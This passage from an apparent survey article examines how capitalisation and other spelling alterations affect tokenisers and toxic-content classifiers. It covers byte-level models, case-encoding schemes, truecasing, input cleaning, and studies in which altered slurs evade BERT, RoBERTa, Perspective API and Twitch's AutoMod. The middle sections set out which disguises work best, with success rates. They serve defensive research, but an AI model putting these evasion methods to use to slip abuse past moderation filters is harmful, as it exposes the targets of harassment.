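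For these benchmark tests, Pagnoni and colleagues lowered the entropy threshold after training, which produced shorter patches and gave the byte model more computation per text. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of using bytes. Even with the extra computation, the model lost 14.9 points on random case.

### Three times the loss on full capitals

Neitemeier and colleagues compared their model with a subword model at three sizes, with about 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters in the subword version. They trained both on the same text with about the same amount of computation. The subword model used a BPE tokeniser with 64,000 entries, built from the training text.

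They then altered the questions in several multiple-choice tests, including HellaSwag and the ARC science questions. In some versions they shuffled, replaced or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, and in another they put everything in capitals. The byte-and-word model lost less accuracy than the subword model on all of them. On full capitals, the subword model's accuracy fell three times as much.

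In the example completions, the byte-and-word model continued "THE QUICK BROWN FOX" with "JUMPED OVER THE LAZY DOG", while the subword model continued it with "by John Updike". Given "The quick brwon", the byte-and-word model completed the familiar sentence, while the subword model produced "-out of the 1980s".

The threefold figure is an average over several tests, and on some of them the models were barely better than chance before the alteration. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the smallest byte-and-word model scored 26.0% and the smallest subword model 27.6%. A model that starts close to the 25% expected from guessing has little accuracy to lose, so such tests add almost nothing to the measured drop and can make a model look robust when it could not do the task.

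The largest models' scores had more room to fall. On HellaSwag, the byte-and-word model scored 56.3% on unaltered text and the subword model 57.3%. These scores are more informative than those on MMLU, but are still far below the 80% scored by the models that Pagnoni and colleagues tested.

### When the grouping depends on capitals

A byte model can lose the benefit of reading bytes if the rule that groups them is sensitive to capitals. Byte2Word, a byte-based model from 2022, did badly on random case because the program that divided its input into words also split words at capital letters. Such a model would receive "RuNnInG" as several short words, with much the same effect as when a subword vocabulary breaks up a word.

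Splitting at spaces avoids this problem but is open to another, because an inserted or deleted space changes the number of words. Learned boundaries fall somewhere between the two. In H-Net, a byte model that learns where to divide its input, a component compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes. If their similarity is s, on a scale from −1 to 1, the probability of a boundary is:

p = (1 − s) / 2

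The cut-off for a boundary is a probability of 0.5. A similarity of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.2 and so no boundary, while a similarity of −0.4 gives 0.7 and so a boundary. A capital in an unusual place can change the vectors and so add or remove a boundary. How often this happens depends on what the model has learned.

Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, changed how H-Net learns the boundaries between groups of bytes. The original uses a fixed target for average group size, six bytes in their experiments. Their version raises the target from five towards 6.5 during training. They report that this made the model more robust to altered HellaSwag text than a fixed target did. Since both versions read bytes, the improvement must come from how the model groups them.

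Altıntaş and colleagues also tested two finished models that group bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer with a billion parameters lost 6% on noisy English text, slightly less than the 8% lost by Llama 3.2 at the same size. Bolmo lost 23% with a billion parameters, more than any of the fourteen TokSuite models, and 11% with 7 billion. The researchers suggest that learned groups can have the same weaknesses as learned tokens, because both reflect the training text.

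### Text without capitals

Chinese has no capitals, so only other alterations matter. Many people enter Chinese by typing its pronunciation in Latin letters, a system called Pinyin, so typing errors usually produce a wrong character that sounds similar. Scanning software tends to confuse characters that look alike. In both cases, a wrong character usually changes at most three bytes.

The byte-level TokSuite model was comparatively robust to these errors. It lost 11% of its accuracy to typing errors in Chinese, against an average of 19%, and 11% to scanning errors, against 24%. It lost 46% when the whole question was in Pinyin, the smallest loss of the fourteen models. On traditional characters, which Taiwan and Hong Kong use in place of the simplified ones in the training text, it was among the worst models, losing 18% against an average of 11%.

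In Chinese, BLOOM's subword tokeniser, which has a large vocabulary of about 250,000 entries, was as robust as the byte-level model ByT5 to both typing and scanning errors. Its sequences were less than a quarter as long, at 1.16 tokens per word compared with five for ByT5.

### A byte-level model for toxic comments

Nearly all of these tests use general questions, but developers have also applied the approach to abusive text. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), by Lees, Tran and colleagues, describes a byte-level model for Google's service for scoring toxic comments. The model learns to combine neighbouring bytes instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary, and a single model serves many languages. The evaluation included disguised words that people could still read, comments that mix languages, and hateful uses of emoji. The researchers reported better results than strong existing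 models and put the system into service, so the longer sequences did not make byte-level classification impractical for a large public filter.

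## Why people evading filters alter capitals, and which classifiers it affects

Someone who wants to get an abusive message past a filter needs an alteration that changes the classifier's decision but not what readers understand. Unusual capitals can do this if the classifier is cased, but they have no effect if every part of the filter works on lowercased text.

### Why capitals appeal to evaders

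Readers can usually understand words with unusual capitals because every letter is still in its place. In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) tested this by replacing one word in each of a set of toxic comments with an altered form that people had used online. Five crowd workers per comment judged whether the altered word could stand in for the original. They accepted 78% of the alterations overall and 88.8% of those in which the capitals added a second meaning, the highest rate among the five kinds of alteration. They rejected more than 30% of the alterations that left out letters or used symbols. The workers saw the original word next to the altered one, so the test does not show how many would have recognised the altered word on its own.

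Capitals can add meaning, as in "democRATs", where they turn the party's name into an insult. Ye and colleagues point out that lowercasing removes the insult. An uncased classifier therefore gives "democRATs" the same score as the neutral "democrats".

Changing capitals is also easy, since it needs no foreign keyboard or special software. A word of nine letters, such as "democrats", has 512 capitalisations, so an evader whose message is blocked can try many others. If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting through, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure would probably be lower, since a classifier that recognises one odd form of a word is more likely to recognise the next. An uncased classifier gives all 512 forms the same score, so changing only the capitals of a blocked message won't get it through.

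Operators cannot simply block unusual capitals, because many honest writers use them too. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected altered words mainly from abusive text and found that most of the words, such as "Hi-Larious", were not abusive. Ye and colleagues list joking and visual effect as motives, along with avoiding filters.

Even if odd capitals were much more common in harmful messages than in harmless ones, a rule that blocked every message containing them would mostly block harmless messages. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and that odd capitals occur in 10% of the harmful messages and 1% of the harmless ones. The rule would block 10 harmful messages and 999 harmless ones.

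### Alterations from real comments

Le and colleagues gathered more than 600,000 altered words from over 18 million sentences in nine collections, including Wikipedia discussions, Reddit, Twitter, news comments and search queries. To find different forms of a word, they extended Soundex, a system for indexing surnames by sound that gives "Smith" and "Smyth" the same code, S530. They grouped words with the same code and kept the forms that were only a few edits apart.

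In one of the paper's examples, "demokRATs" is one edit away from "democrats", so changes in capitals evidently did not count as edits. Many of the collected forms therefore combine unusual capitals with a misspelling, and their results do not isolate the effect of capitals.

Le and colleagues compared their collection with three programs that produce alterations by fixed rules. TextBugger imitates typing errors, VIPER adds accents, and DeepWordBug, as the paper describes it, substitutes homoglyphs. For more than 3,000 offensive words, the researchers checked how many of each method's alterations appeared in 34 million news comments. For five common offensive words, they also counted the alterations that at least 50 different Reddit users had written.

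| Source of the alterations | Found in news comments | Written by at least 50 Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Collected from real text | 55.7% | 82.4% |
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 51.6% |
| VIPER | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 0% |

The collected forms were bound to have high figures because they came from similar comments. The low figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug are more informative, as they suggest that people rarely type accents or homoglyphs to disguise offensive words. A classifier's performance against these alterations is therefore a poor guide to its performance on ordinary abuse. The table doesn't show how common altered words are, because a form counts as found in the news comments even if only one comment contains it.

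The researchers also asked people whether messages altered with the collected forms or messages altered by TextBugger better kept the original meaning. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that everyone preferred the collected forms, crowd workers averaged 0.82 and professional annotators 0.75.

### Uncased BERT and cased RoBERTa

In their main experiment, Le and colleagues fine-tuned and tested two older models, uncased BERT and cased RoBERTa, on separate data sets of toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. On unaltered text, RoBERTa matched BERT on toxic comments (both had an F1 score of 0.85) and cyberbullying (0.84), and did better on hate speech (0.97 against 0.91).

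The researchers then drew 200 messages at random from each test set and altered them to make the classifier label harmful messages as acceptable, using test software that could try many alterations of each message. They repeated this with two more random draws. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Alterations | BERT: toxic comments | BERT: hate speech | BERT: cyber-bullying | RoBERTa: toxic comments | RoBERTa: hate speech | RoBERTa: cyber-bullying |
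|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected (capitals and spelling) | 72 | 82 | 71 | 84 | 93 | 78 |
| TextBugger (spelling) | 76 | 94 | 78 | 77 | 87 | 72 |
| DeepWordBug (homoglyphs) | 56 | 68 | 50 | 52 | 42 | 38 |
| VIPER (accents) | 8 | 1 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

The collected alterations succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT on all three data sets, averaging 85% against RoBERTa and 75% against BERT. TextBugger, which ignores capitals, averaged 79% against RoBERTa and 83% against BERT, which suggests that RoBERTa is not simply the weaker model. Since the collected alterations include changes to capitals, capitals are a likely reason they succeeded more often against RoBERTa.

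The size of the effect is uncertain, because the two models differ in more than their treatment of capitals. RoBERTa was trained on much more text, and its tokeniser uses byte-level BPE instead of WordPiece and keeps accents. A cleaner test would compare cased and uncased BERT on alterations that change only the capitals.

Uncased BERT ignores capitals, so the spelling changes alone succeeded against it in about three-quarters of cases. Lowercasing therefore prevents evasion through altered capitals but not through altered spelling, which works nearly as well.

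### What normalisation changed

Accents show the effect of normalisation most clearly. VIPER almost always succeeded against RoBERTa and rarely against BERT, whose tokeniser strips accents. When the researchers stripped accents from RoBERTa's input too, VIPER's success rates fell from 100%, 100% and 99% to 9%, 5% and 17%, close to the rates for BERT. The model stayed the same, so the missing normalisation step had caused nearly all of the weakness. The experiment did not include the equivalent test for capitals, which would lowercase RoBERTa's input.

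Converting homoglyphs to ordinary letters had a similar effect on DeepWordBug. When accents were also stripped, the attack succeeded at most 6% of the time against either model.

Le and colleagues also added a spelling corrector to the other two cleaning steps and tested all three together. The next table shows the average success rates, in per cent, across the three data sets.

| Alterations | BERT | BERT, cleaned input | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, cleaned input |
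|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 83 | 69 | 79 | 64 |
| Collected | 75 | 63 | 85 | 84 |

Cleaning lowered TextBugger's success by about the same amount for both models. It also helped BERT against the collected forms, but hardly helped RoBERTa against them. This may be because the corrector fixed some of the spellings but kept the unusual capitals, which only BERT's tokeniser then converted to lower case. If so, a developer with a cased model cannot rely on a spelling corrector to deal with capitals.

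The paper's abstract gives higher success rates, around 83% for BERT and 91% for RoBERTa. These are averages after all three cleaning steps for a combined method that can choose between the collected forms and TextBugger's. The abstract does not mention the combination, so readers can easily mistake the figures for those of human-written alterations alone.

### Training on altered words or on sounds

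Le and colleagues tried two defences. The first was adversarial training, which adds altered examples with their original labels to the training data. They collected the alterations from the 34 million news comments, separately from those used in the attack, and trained BERT on equal numbers of altered and ordinary examples. The second was a small neural network that received each word's sound code instead of its spelling.

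The table shows the attack success rates, in per cent, for the collected forms and for the combined method.

| Classifier | Collected: toxic comments | Collected: hate speech | Collected: cyber-bullying | Combined: toxic comments | Combined: cyber-bullying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 72 | 82 | 71 | 82 | 88 |
| BERT with adversarial training | 41 | 30 | 35 | 72 | 67 |
| Sound-based network | 14 | 2 | 15 | 86 | 92 |

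Adversarial training cut the average success rate of the collected forms from 75% to 35%. It helped much less against the combined method, which could also use TextBugger's alterations, a kind that the training examples did not include. Even for the collected forms, the drop may somewhat overstate the benefit of training, because people reuse the same disguises. More than half of the collected forms of offensive words also occur in news comments, apparently the same comments that supplied the training alterations.

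Lowercasing removes differences in capitals, and the sound-based network also removes differences in spelling, because it receives the same input for all words with the same sound code. It did well against the collected forms partly because the researchers had used sound codes to find them. It did no better than ordinary BERT against the combined method. Sound codes can also make unrelated words identical, and the paper does not report how many harmless messages the network would block.

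### Detection rates on NoisyHate

The attack success rates apply to an evader who can keep trying. NoisyHate comes closer to measuring a single attempt, because it contains one fixed alteration per comment. Ye and colleagues chose a word that affected a BERT classifier's prediction and replaced it with an altered form collected by the same method. After crowd workers checked the results, 1,339 altered comments remained.

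All the comments are toxic, so a classifier's accuracy is the share it catches. At a threshold of 0.5, Google's Perspective service caught 81.4% of the original comments and 67.2% of the altered ones, in which one word was changed. A RoBERTa model caught the highest share of the originals, 91.5%, but fewer than 55.7% of the altered comments, a drop of more than 35 points.

NoisyHate includes two kinds of altered capitals, but the published detection rates combine them with repeated letters, missing letters and symbols, so it's unclear how much of the drop in detection came from capitals. The collection contains no harmless comments, so the rates also don't measure whether more of those would be blocked.

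In tests by Ye and colleagues, spelling correctors restored between 87% and 96% of the words with altered capitals, but the researchers lowercased the correctors' output before checking it. A corrector that left "sTuPId" unchanged would have counted as successful, so the high figures mostly reflect lowercasing.

### Perspective since 2017

Perspective has been a common target for such tests since its launch. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) altered nine toxic phrases from the service's website with misspellings and added punctuation or spaces, but did not change the capitals. The toxicity scores fell from 79–91% to 2–20%.

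The researchers also found that inserting "not" into the phrases hardly lowered their scores. "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, down from 89% without the "not". The service apparently relied heavily on individual toxic words, which would explain why disguising those words was so effective. As one countermeasure, Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users whose messages repeatedly failed the filter, which would limit the number of attempts whatever kind of alteration the evader used.

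These results are out of date. When Ye and colleagues repeated some of the early tests in 2022, a phrase with a doubled letter in "idiot" scored 0.88, up from 0.20 in 2017, and one with a full stop inside "moron" scored 0.86, up from 0.13. But fixing known examples does not make a service robust to new ones. Le and colleagues tested Perspective on 200 toxic comments, and it caught 95% of them unaltered. It caught 90% when they randomly altered a quarter of the words and 82% when they altered half, but only 12% when they used the combined method to choose the alterations. The paper calls these figures precision, the share of flags that are right, but they must be detection rates, because precision on a set of only toxic comments would always be 100%.

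Le and colleagues describe Perspective as case-sensitive. The byte-level model that Lees and colleagues later deployed takes a comment's raw bytes as input, so capitals reach it unless another part of the service lowercases the text first.

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and researchers will then be unable to repeat any of these tests. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) draw lessons from the closure for research that has relied on the service as a measuring tool.

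### Audits of moderation services

Three audits from 2025 show that altered wording or spelling still gets past some services that platforms and developers use, but the audits did not test the effect of capitals alone.

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, the tool that moderates chat messages on the streaming platform Twitch. They put 50 offensive words and phrases into sentences written by GPT-4o, then altered the words and phrases in six ways, changing their spelling, spacing, symbols or letter order. AutoMod blocked all the unaltered sentences but only 0% to 42% of the altered ones, depending on the kind of alteration. It did much better on a few very common slurs, catching every altered form but one. Twitch may have covered the variants of these words specifically, which is impractical for a whole vocabulary.

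Many hateful messages get through AutoMod without any disguise. At its strictest setting, it caught only 22% of the hateful messages in the main test. It caught most of those because they contained slurs. When researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful messages it had missed, it blocked all of them. Altering capitals or spelling is therefore mainly useful to people who insist on using particular words.

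*Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google and Clarifai, as well as Perspective, on comments altered by translating a sentence into German and back or by having a language model paraphrase the text. Translation changed few decisions, but paraphrasing changed many. After paraphrasing, OpenAI's service flagged only 35% of the political Reddit comments it had flagged before. Some of these changes were correct because the paraphrase had removed the harm, but a manual check of 100 harmful Reddit comments found only 16 such cases. The experiment measured robustness to changes in wording, so lowercasing the text would not have helped.

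*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the audits, sent five million queries to five commercial services. It tested altered text by swapping the name of one social group for another, to see whether the services treated the groups equally. It also measured error rates on a balanced set of unaltered public comments. Google's Natural Language service missed only 1.8% of the toxic comments but wrongly flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones, while Perspective missed 20.9% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. A robustness test that used only toxic messages would not reveal Google's high rate of false alarms.

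Hartmann and colleagues report that Amazon's service uses classifiers based on multilingual BERT. That model has cased and uncased versions, so capitals may or may not affect the scores. Customers can check by sending the same message in two capitalisations. If the service always gives identical text the same score, different scores show that capitals affect the result. Equal scores for one pair are weaker evidence that capitals have no effect, because a cased classifier may happen to score both versions the same.

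## Keeping case information without case-dependent tokens

A tokeniser can lowercase a text and still tell the model which words had capitals. Several designs do this by storing a word's identity and its capitals separately, so that "Running" and "RUNNING" share what the model has learned about "running". In return, they usually give up the guarantee that plain lowercasing provides. If c(x) is the record of the capitals in a text x, the classifier computes

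f(x) = h(lower(x), c(x))

Changing the capitals changes the case record c(x) but not lower(x), so the score can still change. How much it changes depends on how the model has learned to use that record.

### A label added to the word's vector

In their study of clinical notes, Paik and von der Wense also introduced independent case encoding. Uncased BERT's tokeniser splits the text as usual, and each token gets one of four labels: lower case, upper case, capitalised or mixed case. Each label has a vector, which the model adds to the three that BERT already uses:

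input = token vector + position vector + segment vector + case vector

"RUNNING in Paris" becomes the tokens "running", "in" and "paris", labelled upper, lower and capitalised. The four new vectors add 3,072 numbers to the smaller BERT model, whose table of token vectors has about 23 million.

The researchers added these vectors to uncased BERT and trained it further on hospital records from MIMIC-III. The table shows the results after 900,000 steps. The first column compares the model with an uncased one that had the same training but no case labels. The other two show how many points the model lost when the researchers converted the text to capitals or to lower case. A negative loss means the model did better on the converted text.

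| Task | Gain over uncased BERT, ordinary text | Loss on capitals | Loss on lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| i2b2 2006 | −0.2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| i2b2 2010 | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| i2b2 2014 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| MNLI, matched | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

This model lost at most 2.5 points on text in full capitals, whereas the cased model with the same amount of training lost between 9.8 and 27.3. Changing the capitals doesn't change the tokens, so the remaining losses come entirely from the labels. These losses are largest on the two tasks of finding identifying details, where longer training made the model depend more on capitals. On the 2006 task, the loss on lower-case text rose from 4.1 points after 200,000 steps to 6.3 after 900,000.

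Paik and von der Wense present the design as a better balance between using capitals and ignoring them. It clearly beats a cased tokeniser on altered capitals, but the first column shows little advantage over an uncased one, since the labels never raised the score by more than a quarter of a point. The labels also made the model somewhat sensitive to capitals, which the uncased model is not.

The labels do leave an evader fewer distinct inputs to try. "Running in Paris" has 14 letters, so it can be capitalised in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, ways. With four possible labels for each of the three words, the model can receive only 4³, or 64, different inputs. A developer can also switch the labels off by marking every word as lower case, which restores the full guarantee. The last column of the table shows how much this would reduce accuracy.

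### UniCase

The tokeniser in Powalski and Stanisławek's UniCase splits a word the same way whether it is in lower case, upper case or title case (with an initial capital). Its vocabulary lists each piece of a word in all three forms. The forms share one base vector, and the model adds a second vector for the capitalisation. If all three words have their own entries, "RUNNING in Paris" becomes "running" plus upper case, "in" plus lower case and "paris" plus title case. A vocabulary of about 90,000 entries needs only 32,000 base vectors.

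Like BERT, UniCase learns by predicting hidden tokens. It predicts the base token and its capitalisation separately, and the training procedure minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = L(base token) + 0.1 × L(case)

If the errors are 2.0 and 0.5, the total is 2.05. The low weight makes the model concentrate on the word.

Powalski and Stanisławek trained UniCase and a standard RoBERTa model from scratch on the same 330 GB of English web text, then fine-tuned both on eight tests from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They repeated the fine-tuning with all texts in lower case and again with all texts in capitals. The table shows the average scores and the scores on SST, where the model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative.

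| Text | UniCase, average | RoBERTa, average | UniCase, SST | RoBERTa, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.29 | 82.87 | 92.78 | 94.04 |
| Lower case | 82.80 | 82.31 | 92.89 | 94.15 |
| Capitals | 83.07 | 77.19 | 92.83 | 89.11 |

RoBERTa's average score fell by 5.7 points on text in capitals, and UniCase's fell by only 0.2. The training examples for each task were also in capitals, so RoBERTa lost those points even after fine-tuning on such text. A model fine-tuned on normally capitalised text and then used on text in capitals would probably lose more. The experiment does not show how UniCase would perform under that mismatch.

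SST is the closest of the eight tests to safety classification, since the model gives one label to one short text. It is also the only one where RoBERTa beat the larger version of UniCase on the original text. Powalski and Stanisławek note that its sentences are already in lower case, so there were no capitals for UniCase to use, but they do not settle on a reason for the gap.

### Markers in the sequence

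Translation systems have to produce capitals as well as read them, and researchers in that field put the information into the text itself. Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, called their version inline casing. They lowercased the text, split it into subwords and inserted a marker token after each subword that had been in capitals or had begun with one. With the markers in italics, "RUNNING in Paris" becomes:

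running · *upper* · in · paris · *title*

The systems translated posts from Reddit, where people often use capitals for emphasis. Inline casing and the other measures against noisy text made little or no difference to the scores. Bérard and colleagues attribute this to the test set, in which they counted only 36 unusually capitalised words, and suggest using one entirely in capitals.

Jain, Khayrallah and colleagues (2023), in *Perplexity-Driven Case Encoding Needs Augmentation for CAPITALIZATION Robustness*, ran such a test. They also tried to fix a drawback of inline casing, which is that a sentence in full capitals becomes twice as long. Their design lowercases the text and attaches the marker to the front of the word before the tokeniser builds its vocabulary. The Unigram algorithm then decides from the training text whether to keep marker and word together. "This" is common, so *title*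 and "this" form one token, while "IS" is rare and becomes two. The likely result for the example is:

*upper* · running · in · *title*+paris

A run of three or more words in capitals gets a single marker at the start and another where it ends.

The researchers trained translation models with and without altered capitals in the training text. In the altered version, they converted 3% of the examples to capitals, 3% to lower case and, for English source text, 3% to title case. The table shows quality scores for translations from English. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

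| Encoding | German: ordinary | German: capitals | German: capitals, altered training text | Japanese: ordinary | Japanese: capitals | Japanese: capitals, altered training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 35.2 | 60.9 | 32.0 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Inline casing | 64.9 | 56.9 | 66.6 | 30.9 | 29.6 | – |
| Jain and colleagues | 66.5 | 35.2 | 66.0 | 31.9 | 30.5 | 31.9 |

For German, the new encoding alone did no better on capitals than no encoding. Jain and colleagues explain that a vocabulary fitted to ordinary text reflects how rarely people write in capitals, rather than how much users expect a system to handle them. Altering the training text raised the score from 35.2 to 66.0.

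The Japanese results suggest that the German model may often have interpreted capitalised English correctly and failed only to write its translation in capitals. The German translation had to be in capitals too, and the score counts "haus" and "HAUS" as different. In translation into Japanese, which has no capitals, the model with the encoding alone came within 1.4 points of its score on ordinary text, while the model without it lost 11.1 points. A classifier writes no text, so the Japanese figures are the better guide to what it would gain from the encoding.

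The encoding alone did not help with lower-case text. The Japanese score fell from 31.9 to 28.5, about as much as it did without any encoding. Training on altered text again removed most of the loss.

The new encoding was also much faster. With altered training text, it took 9% longer to translate capitalised English into German than the standard model took on ordinary text, while inline casing took 93% longer. The encoding saves time partly by merging markers with words, but this can make tokens depend on capitals again, as when *title*+paris is one token and "paris" another.

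Land and Meister ran into the same effect in their work on duplicate vocabulary entries. Besides marking word boundaries, one of their schemes puts a code before every word that is entirely in capitals or has only an initial capital:

*upper* · running · in · *title* · paris

The share of English BPE entries that differed from another entry only in capitals fell only from 35.8% to 33.6%, because the algorithm that builds the vocabulary may merge a code with its word. The codes slightly improved text prediction in English and Russian beyond what the boundary markers had achieved, and hardly changed the number of tokens.

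### What happens to mixed capitals

These designs differ most clearly on words such as "RuNnInG". *The Functionalizer* (Makowski and Guter, 2026) describes the most detailed record, a tokenising scheme that stores a code for every capital letter with its position in the word. Positions count from 0, so "Paris" becomes *capital 0* followed by "paris", while "RUNNING" needs seven codes, from *capital 0* to *capital 6*, before "running".

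The next table applies the rules of each design to "RuNnInG", assuming that the vocabulary contains the lower-case pieces.

| Design | Result for "RuNnInG" |
|---|---|
| Independent case encoding | running, labelled mixed |
| UniCase | ru, nn, in and g, each with its own label |
| Inline casing | ru · *title* · nn · *title* · in · *title* · g · *title* |
| Jain and colleagues | *title*+ru, *title*+nn, *title*+in, *title*+g, or the same with separate markers |
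| Land and Meister | RuNnInG, split as by a cased tokeniser |
| Makowski and Guter | *capital 0* · *capital 2* · *capital 4* · *capital 6* · running |

The differences follow from what each model has to produce. A translation system or chatbot must turn its tokens back into exact text. A single "mixed" label is not enough for this, because 125 capitalisations of "running" would share it. A reversible design has to record each capital, divide the word into pieces that simple labels can describe, or leave the word as it is. An encoder used for classification never has to restore the text, so Paik and von der Wense could discard the exact pattern of capitals.

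Discarding the positions of the capitals in a mixed-case word helps a safety classifier because "RuNnInG" keeps the token "running", and someone trying to evade the classifier gains nothing by using another mixed form of the word. But "iPhone" and "PhD" get the same mixed-case label as "sTuPiD", so the label is little help in judging whether the capitals are suspicious. Mixed capitals break up the word in UniCase, inline casing and Jain and colleagues' encoding, much as they do with an ordinary cased tokeniser.

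Makowski and Guter's scheme keeps the word whole but makes the text longer. The worst case is text in full capitals, where a message of 20 five-letter words would need 100 extra codes unless the tokeniser merged some of them. These could push the end of a message past the model's length limit. On ordinary text, the scheme used 8.6% more tokens for prose and 18.8% more for program code, but these figures include codes for accents and repeated characters. A small language model trained with the scheme predicted prose as well as one with a standard tokeniser.

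None of these experiments measured robustness to mixed capitals. Jain and colleagues say that they neither trained nor tested on such text and that their method may not suit it. It is also unknown how well Paik and von der Wense's "mixed" label works in practice.

### Predicting the proper capitals

Truecasing ignores the writer's capitals and predicts what they should have been. A truecaser might turn "RUNNING in Paris" into "running in paris" and then into "Running in Paris".

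*Robust Named Entity Recognition with Truecasing Pretraining* (Mayhew, Gupta and Roth, 2020) uses a truecaser to help a model find names. The truecaser reads a sentence character by character and gives each character a probability of being a capital. It needs no hand-labelled examples, because well-edited text supplies the correct answers and a lowercased copy serves as the input. The name finder receives these probabilities alongside its usual vectors for characters and words.

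A name finder trained on ordinary news text scored an F1 of 90.2 on similar text and 24.3 when that text was lowercased. Adding the truecaser raised scores on lowercased text by an average of 12.5 points over three data sets, without lowering the average on ordinary text.

The truecaser helped much less when the researchers also lowercased the training text. It added an average of 1.4 points to a model with older word vectors and 0.3 points to one built on uncased BERT, which had evidently learned to recognise most names from the surrounding words. Like any model that receives only lowercased text, a truecaser can tell "Poles" from "poles" only by context.

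A more accurate truecaser was not always more useful. On the news data, the truecaser trained on that data set predicted capitals best, with an F1 of 81.9, but it lowered the name finder's score from 87.4 to 85.3. One trained on web text reached an F1 of only 58.6 but raised the name finder's score to 88.3. Mayhew and colleagues had removed from the web text many capitals that do not mark names, such as those at the start of sentences, so this truecaser learned mainly to predict the capitals that do.

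Informal writing was the hardest to truecase. On Twitter posts, the truecaser trained on web text scored 30.6, and even one trained on Twitter posts reached only 52.3. Many such posts follow no capitalisation convention that a program could learn, and they resemble the messages a safety classifier has to label.

Truecasing can keep the guarantee of lowercasing. If t stands for the truecaser and it sees only the lowercased text, the classifier computes

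f(x) = h(lower(x), t(lower(x)))

which is the same for every capitalisation. The order of the steps matters. Mayhew and colleagues left 20% of the truecaser's training sentences in their original form so that it would preserve capitals already present. If such a truecaser receives the raw message, the writer's capitals can influence the score again.

### The designs compared

In the table, "words" means the lower-case tokens without their markers or labels.

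| Design | Same tokens after a case-only change? | Same score? | Added length | Use with an existing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent case encoding | Yes | Not guaranteed | None | Added to uncased BERT, with further training |
| UniCase | Yes, except for mixed capitals | Not guaranteed | None, except for mixed capitals | Trained from scratch |
| Inline casing | Words only, except for mixed capitals | Not guaranteed | One marker per capitalised token | Trained from scratch |
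| Jain and colleagues | No, since markers can merge with words | Not guaranteed | 3% in ordinary German output, 9% in capitals | Trained from scratch |
| Land and Meister | No, for the same reason | Not guaranteed | Almost none on average | Trained from scratch |
| Makowski and Guter | Words only | Not guaranteed | 8.6% in prose, more in capitals | Trained from scratch |
| Truecasing of lowercased text | Yes | Yes | None | Added to an uncased model, with training for the task |

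The researchers trained from scratch. A developer could instead add marker tokens to an existing model's vocabulary, but would have to train the model to use them.

### Adoption

Land and Meister write that few modern language models have adopted earlier proposals for separating words from their capitals. Llama 3, Gemma 3, Mistral, ModernBERT and mmBERT all use ordinary cased tokenisers. Truecasers have become rare in translation, but they have other uses. According to Jain and colleagues, only 3 of the 25 system descriptions at a 2022 translation competition mentioned one. In *Capitalization Normalization for Language Modeling*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues corrected the capitals in text written by users before training a language model on it. The model predicted text as well as one trained on correctly capitalised text.

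Anthropic's Claude is probably the main exception among large language models. Land and Meister based their case codes on tokenisation examples that Anthropic published in 2025 and on outsiders' attempts to reconstruct Claude's tokeniser. TokenMonster also uses capitalisation codes, as its results in the TokSuite experiment suggested. No published safety classifier appears to use any of these designs.

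## Cleaning the input and training on altered text

Developers who keep an ordinary cased tokeniser can still make a classifier more robust by cleaning each message before it reaches the tokeniser, or by training the classifier on altered messages. If cleaning reverses an alteration exactly, the classifier is guaranteed to give the same answer as it would for the original message. However, cleaning can also damage harmless text. Training avoids this damage because it leaves the message unchanged, but it only makes correct answers on altered text more likely.

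### Cleaning by fixed rules

The Polish classifier Baszta cleans its input with a canonicaliser, a program that turns different written forms of a word into one standard form. It replaces Cyrillic and Greek homoglyphs with Latin letters, closes the gaps in spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated characters, and turns digits used as letters back into letters. It does not change web addresses, email addresses or numbers. The table shows these steps applied to an invented English example.

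| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Input, with a Cyrillic "р" | s t u u u р 1 d |
| Replace homoglyphs | s t u u u p 1 d |
| Repair spacing | stuuup1d |
| Collapse repeats | stup1d |
| Reverse digits | stupid |

The order of these steps can matter. If the program changed digits back to letters before repairing the spacing, the rule that protects numbers would leave the isolated "1" unchanged.

Górski and colleagues tested the canonicaliser on their 520 difficult prompts, using the thresholds they had fitted on data that included safe texts. They altered the prompts in six ways and measured macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories. Macro F1 was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

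| Alteration | Macro F1 | Macro F1, cleaned | Flip rate | Flip rate, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
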